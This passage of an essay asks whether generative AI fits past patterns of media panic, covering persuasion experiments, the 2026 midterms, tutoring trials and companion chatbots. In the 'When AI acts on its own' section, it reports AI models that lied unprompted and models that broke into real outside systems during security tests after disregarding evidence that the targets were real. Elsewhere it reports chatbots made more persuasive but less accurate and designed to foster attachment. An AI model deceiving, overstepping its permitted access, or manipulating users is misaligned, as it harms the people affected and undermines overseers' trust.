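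Meta's own research supports them. In 2020 the company asked a random group of users to leave Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to court documents made public in November 2025, Meta stopped the work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by media coverage of the company. Participants' expectations can bias such trials, but that was a reason to design a better trial.

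Faster research would not have answered every question, because smartphones reached teenagers in most rich countries within a few years of each other, leaving few places for comparison.

Governments and courts are now acting. Australia passed its law in 2024, about twelve years after the turn in the American figures, and Britain, France, Spain and other countries have followed with laws or proposals. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta, and the California jury also found against YouTube, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026). The response came too late for anyone who was 13 in 2012. But platforms that haven't asked users their ages can still be required to, so the poor start of Australia's law doesn't show that social media is beyond control.

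### Why able researchers disagree

In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues, including Haidt and Rausch, asked more than 120 researchers to judge 26 claims about phones, social media and adolescents. Over 90 per cent accepted that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use goes along with attention problems. They accepted more cautious statements about girls, such as that social media use "may be associated" with body dissatisfaction, and regarded the evidence for age limits and school bans as preliminary. Most of these experts therefore share Haidt's concern, but their answers do not show that they think social media caused the rise in distress.

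Some of the disagreement is about how much proof to demand. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which a claim need only be probably true. The statistician Aaron Brown told Haidt that he distrusts any field of research that finds heavy users have less than three times the odds of depression. Under that rule, a product that doubled the risk would not be judged harmful.

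Haidt defends the lower, civil standard by arguing that a mistaken age limit would do little harm and could be reversed. Mchangama and Kosseff disagree, because platforms can't exclude children without checking the age of adults, and a government could later use those checks for surveillance or censorship. The civil standard suits a decision about an age limit with an end date better than a judgement about what happened in 2012, because parents and legislators have to decide now and the historical question can wait.

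Odgers and Haidt are closer on remedies than their reviews of each other suggest. She finds many of his proposals reasonable, including stricter moderation and platforms designed for their users' ages, but expects age limits and phone bans to fail or backfire.

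## Does generative AI meet the criteria?

Generative AI has spread fast enough to meet the criterion of reach. The other criteria are harder to judge because ChatGPT, which made the technology popular, appeared only in November 2022, and people use AI for much besides communication. AI is easiest to compare with older media when it serves as a medium itself, by writing, answering questions, persuading people or keeping them company.

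### Carrying words and making them

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the best-known case that AI breaks with every earlier medium. In *Nexus* (2024) he argues that a printing press could copy a book but not write one, and that a radio set played whatever people at the station chose. AI can produce new texts and make decisions, such as which post a million people see next. One of his main examples is Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, where Facebook's algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. No editor picked those posts, whereas people at the Rwandan station RTLM decided what went on the air.

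Facebook's managers had still set the algorithms' goal of keeping users on the site, and humans had written the posts. The Myanmar case therefore supports Harari's point about decisions more than his point about content, which chatbots illustrate better.

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared software that passes for a person to forged money. A forged banknote harms people besides the shopkeeper who accepts it, because it gives everyone a reason to distrust banknotes. Dennett wanted governments to require a hidden mark on such software's output and to punish companies that left it out. New York's coming law on what chatbots may suggest to children is a much narrower version of the same idea.

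There is a strong case that generative AI introduces a new mechanism. Socrates complained that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back. This remained true of print, radio and television, but a chatbot can answer the question. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum also identified the danger well in advance. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, and a decade later he wrote a book about the risks.

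In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group AI with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a government's categories condense information about millions of people into statistics. A large AI model does something similar with the text and pictures people have put online. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

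This comparison doesn't mean AI is harmless. Farrell and colleagues call the old worries about print and television "reasonable", and point out that editors, peer review and libel law tempered print only because people worked for a long time to establish them. They also warn that AI models may make culture more uniform, because the models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, and that the models' owners can profit from writers' work without paying the writers much.

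Harari could accept most of this, because he describes what the machine does, while Farrell and colleagues mostly describe where its material comes from. But they disagree about whether AI is an agent, meaning something that pursues goals by itself. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were "very far" from the human ability to explore the world and set new goals. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi still called it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

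### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

People tested the fears about AI and elections sooner than most fears about a medium, because the forecasts were for specific dates. Commentators in 2023 predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon", and billions of people were due to vote the following year. In one survey of AI researchers, 86 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information.

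Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) answered the warnings before the elections in *Misinformation reloaded?*. To the fear that AI would produce more falsehood, they replied that the internet already held far more of it than anyone read. Most of it is consumed by a small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, so demand limits how much is read. To the fear of more convincing fakes, they replied that Photoshop had existed for decades and that liars mostly did not bother with it. Reliable news is also much more common than misinformation, so AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance.

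They were also sceptical of fears about personalised propaganda, because reaching people costs more than writing the messages. But they called the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them falsehoods "entirely speculative" and set it aside.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the sceptics had been right about 2024 and that AI mattered far less than familiar influences such as politicians' willingness to lie. They also give reasons to expect little effect from any campaign technology. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

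This forecast has held up well, and better than those of the alarmists. But by 2025 Simon and Altay had added relationships between people and AI to their list of common concerns, two years after calling the possibility speculative. Much of their evidence also comes from advertisements, which can't respond to people as chatbots do.

### What a conversation can do

Experiments published since then suggest that conversation is more persuasive than advertising. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements tested in earlier elections. The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris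 voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger test, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference, which supports what Simon, Altay and Mercier had suspected. Packing the conversation with facts and figures was the most effective method, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

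That last result weakens a reassuring idea that Simon and Altay discuss, that AI may persuade best when the evidence supports it. They based this suggestion on an earlier experiment in which a chatbot reduced people's belief in false conspiracy theories but not in a real one, the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. They may be right, but people can't check every figure during a conversation, and Hackenburg's models evidently became more persuasive by sounding well informed, even when some of their claims were wrong.

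The experiments overstate what a campaign could achieve, because researchers paid people to take part. A campaign would have to find voters willing to argue with its chatbot. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. According to Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 8 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If every one of those chatbots had campaigned for the same party and had the full effect of the Harris chatbot, the average across all adults would have been:

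0.08 × 3.9 ≈ 0.3 points

If 60 per cent of adults used chatbots this way, the figure would be 2.3 points. Small audiences therefore explain much of why AI persuasion has had little effect on elections so far, but the audience for chatbots has been growing quickly. The calculation also assumes that a company instructs its chatbot to take sides. A company could do this secretly, whereas anyone within range of Father Coughlin's signal could hear whom he was attacking.

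### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of AI-generated campaign advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle. If so, campaigns spent very little in 2024:

187,000,000 / 3,000 ≈ $62,000

The quiet of 2024 therefore says almost nothing about AI advertisements in the United States, since there were hardly any.

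Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the AI-made political advertisements in 2026. In one count, reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no AI disclosure. The Republicans then lost heavily. In Texas the Democrat James Talarico won his Senate race despite being one of the year's most frequent subjects of deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or images of real people. These results fit the conclusion Javaid (2026) states in the title *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

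The results rule out the Armageddon, but they don't show that the advertisements had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. A president's party usually loses seats at the midterms, and an advertisement that gained a losing candidate one point would go unnoticed. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar districts with and without the advertisements, as economists did with Coughlin's broadcasts.

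Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and weaker trust, which is also Dennett's worry about forged money. They may be right, but this warning, unlike the earlier one, has no date by which the harm should appear. To make it testable, someone has to say how far trust is expected to fall and by when.

The midterms also produced evidence about chatbots as a source of information. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots accurately answered questions about when, where and how to vote about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, and less often when asked in Spanish. Most people asked factual questions rather than asking whom to vote for. In tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a think tank, chatbots consistently resisted election conspiracy theories.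 But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced it themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

Ahmed also describes an operation that tests one of the sceptics' better arguments. Simon and Altay argue that AI can improve a fake but can hardly make its source more trustworthy, and that people mostly rely on sources they know. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists, and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. Some of the outlets published them, so the operatives could rely on readers' existing trust in those outlets instead of building their own. Nobody has shown that the stories changed any reader's mind.

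### Learning with a chatbot

Most evidence on how television affected learning came decades after its arrival, but researchers began testing AI tutors within about a year of ChatGPT's launch. Their results differ widely.

| Trial | Who took part | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2026), *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Pupils using Google's Gemini with their teachers for eight weeks | Mathematics scores up by 0.26 standard deviations |
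| Oreopoulos and Low (2026), *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, much like those from the same lessons without an AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues (2026), *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Classes of 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades down by 0.37 standard deviations |

If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and the loss at the American university would move an average student down to about the 36th. Google tested its own product, so an independent repeat would be useful. Pupils in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, so that trial is better evidence of whether children will open such a program than of how it affects them.

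An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils suggests one reason for the disagreement. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some classes an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a tutoring version that offered hints instead of answers. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and those with the tutoring version did 127 per cent better. In a subsequent exam without chatbots, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had one, while the tutoring version did no clear harm.

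The Turkish study, which had a control group, found the kind of loss that King Thamus expected from writing. As with television, the outcome depends on what the medium replaces. Getting an answer from a chatbot spares a pupil the effort of finding it, but in a crowded class it may also give her an explanation she would otherwise have gone without. This might also explain the difference between Sierra Leone and the American university, but nobody has tested it.

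All these effects are far larger than the 0.02 standard deviations a year that Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated for early American television. The estimates aren't quite comparable, because Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how years of having television in their city affected children's general abilities, while the AI trials measured how a few weeks or months of studying a subject affected scores on a test of that subject. Large gains in short educational trials often shrink when ordinary schools adopt the method.

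### Company

Trials of AI companions have so far tested adults, and they disagree partly because they lasted for different lengths of time.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos did. The benefit recurred each day over a week. But a week may be too short to detect the risk critics describe, that people will gradually give up human company.

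A four-week trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and for personal or impersonal conversations. People who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent using it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Mary Preston's study of radio thrillers had the same problem, because nervous children may have chosen to listen more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

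In trials with 3,532 people, Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's inner workings to vary how much relationship-seeking behaviour it showed towards users, then assigned people to the different versions for a month. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, yet became more attached to them and keener to continue using them. Psychologists associate this pattern of liking something less while wanting it more with addiction. A month of conversation produced no measurable benefit to people's mental or social health and no clear harm.

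These results make dependence a more serious worry than "radio addiction" was, because Kirk and colleagues caused the attachment by changing the software. But the results cover only a month, and nobody has run a comparable trial on children like Redeker's daughter. Companies also choose how warm to make a chatbot. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that AI need not be conversational, much as Raymond Williams argued that broadcasting did not have to mean a set in every home.

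### Who sets the pace?

Researchers ran the trials on the AI available at the time, and it has changed quickly since. As of December 2026, the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but argue that it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. They place this view on a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. Technological determinists take only the potential seriously, because they expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to remove the obstacles. Defenders of existing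 institutions see the obstacles clearly but treat them as a reason to leave things as they are.

Their example is medicine, and some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test on patients. If AI makes discovery a hundred times faster, the whole process takes:

4/100 + 8 ≈ 8 years

A hundredfold improvement in one stage has shortened the wait by only a third. Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask whether testing could also become faster, through changes to rules and institutions as well as better software.

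The position develops *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They counted even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant, and the essay is compatible with AI bringing as much change as printing did.

Those who disagree think AI can remove the delay. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Prospect magazine contrasts with Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI systems to take over AI research. Each generation would then help build the next, and human researchers would no longer limit the pace of progress. The resulting systems could also do much of the work that made earlier technologies slow to spread, such as rewriting a company's software or running its accounts. On this view, society might have a few years to adapt to AI, compared with the more than a century it had to establish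 editors, copyright and libel law around the press.

The blogger oliviahelens suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the normal-technology essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the essay could still be right.

The disagreement is about which of the slow steps an AI system could do. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. But they grant that AI has made rapid progress on easily verified tasks. Some AI research work is of this kind, such as making a program run faster or a model score higher. Other steps, such as persuading a hospital to trust a new treatment or a parliament to pass a law, require people's consent.

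Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about how fast AI will spread, lawmakers may still be too slow. Facebook and smartphones spread only as fast as people ordinarily adopt new technology, yet Australia's age limit for social media came about twelve years after depression began to rise among American teenagers.

### When AI acts on its own

People fear AI as a medium, but some also fear that AI systems will pursue aims that nobody gave them. Kokotajlo believes that AI developers have already caught their systems lying without being instructed or trained to. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real.

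Past media offer little guidance on AI systems that break into networks, because such systems can do harm without convincing anybody. Every harm attributed to print, radio or television passed through an audience. Kramer's handbook hurt no one until a judge acted on it, and RTLM's broadcasts could lead to killings only if listeners, or at least their neighbours, were willing to kill. Editors, regulators and sceptical audiences could interrupt the harm before anyone acted, which is one reason media so often had less effect than people feared.

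The record of media panics is therefore the wrong reference class for this fear. It gives us no more reason for reassurance than the story of coffee does, and no reason for alarm either. Computer viruses or industrial accidents would be closer comparisons, though a virus cannot devise a new plan when the old one fails. Farrell and colleagues' comparison with markets and bureaucracies is still useful for asking who profits from AI or whether culture becomes more uniform, but it too fits this fear poorly, because it was never meant to cover systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

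The two kinds of fear can overlap. If an AI system pursuing its own aims tried to persuade people to help it, research on persuasion would be relevant, but only to the part of the danger that depends on people agreeing to help.

### Which criteria can anyone judge yet?

| Criterion | Generative AI as a medium, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reach and speed | Met, if occasional users count |
| New mechanism, named in advance | Met: it answers, and Weizenbaum described the risk decades earlier |
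| Departure from trend | Too early for most outcomes |
| Change follows arrival | Hardly testable, because it reached most places at once |
| Experiments or natural experiments | Partly met: real effects on opinions, learning and attachment, in short trials |
| Large effect | Not shown for society as a whole |
| No adjustment in time, or no way back | Disputed, and it depends on the kind of AI |

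Researchers have good experiments on how generative AI affects individuals, but almost no evidence of how it affects whole societies. The order was reversed for print and television, where researchers found changes in cities or elections long before anyone could run a good experiment on individuals. The experiments on AI can't replace evidence about societies, because they miss effects that spread between people, such as what happens to a school when every pupil can get an essay written in a minute.

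In most countries, anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT within days of its launch, which makes it difficult to compare places with and without it. Italy became an exception when its privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as people got around the block. Because the study measures how programmers coped with suddenly losing a tool, it does not measure how a country changes over years of using it. Schools or regions that adopt AI at different times may eventually give researchers a comparison closer to the one the American licence freeze provided.

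Whether society could undo a mistake depends on who holds the software. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user overnight, whereas a printer couldn't change copies of the *Malleus* already sold. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone can then keep a copy. A later rule can restrict how people use the model but can't recall those copies, much as the popes couldn't recall Luther's printed works after 1517.
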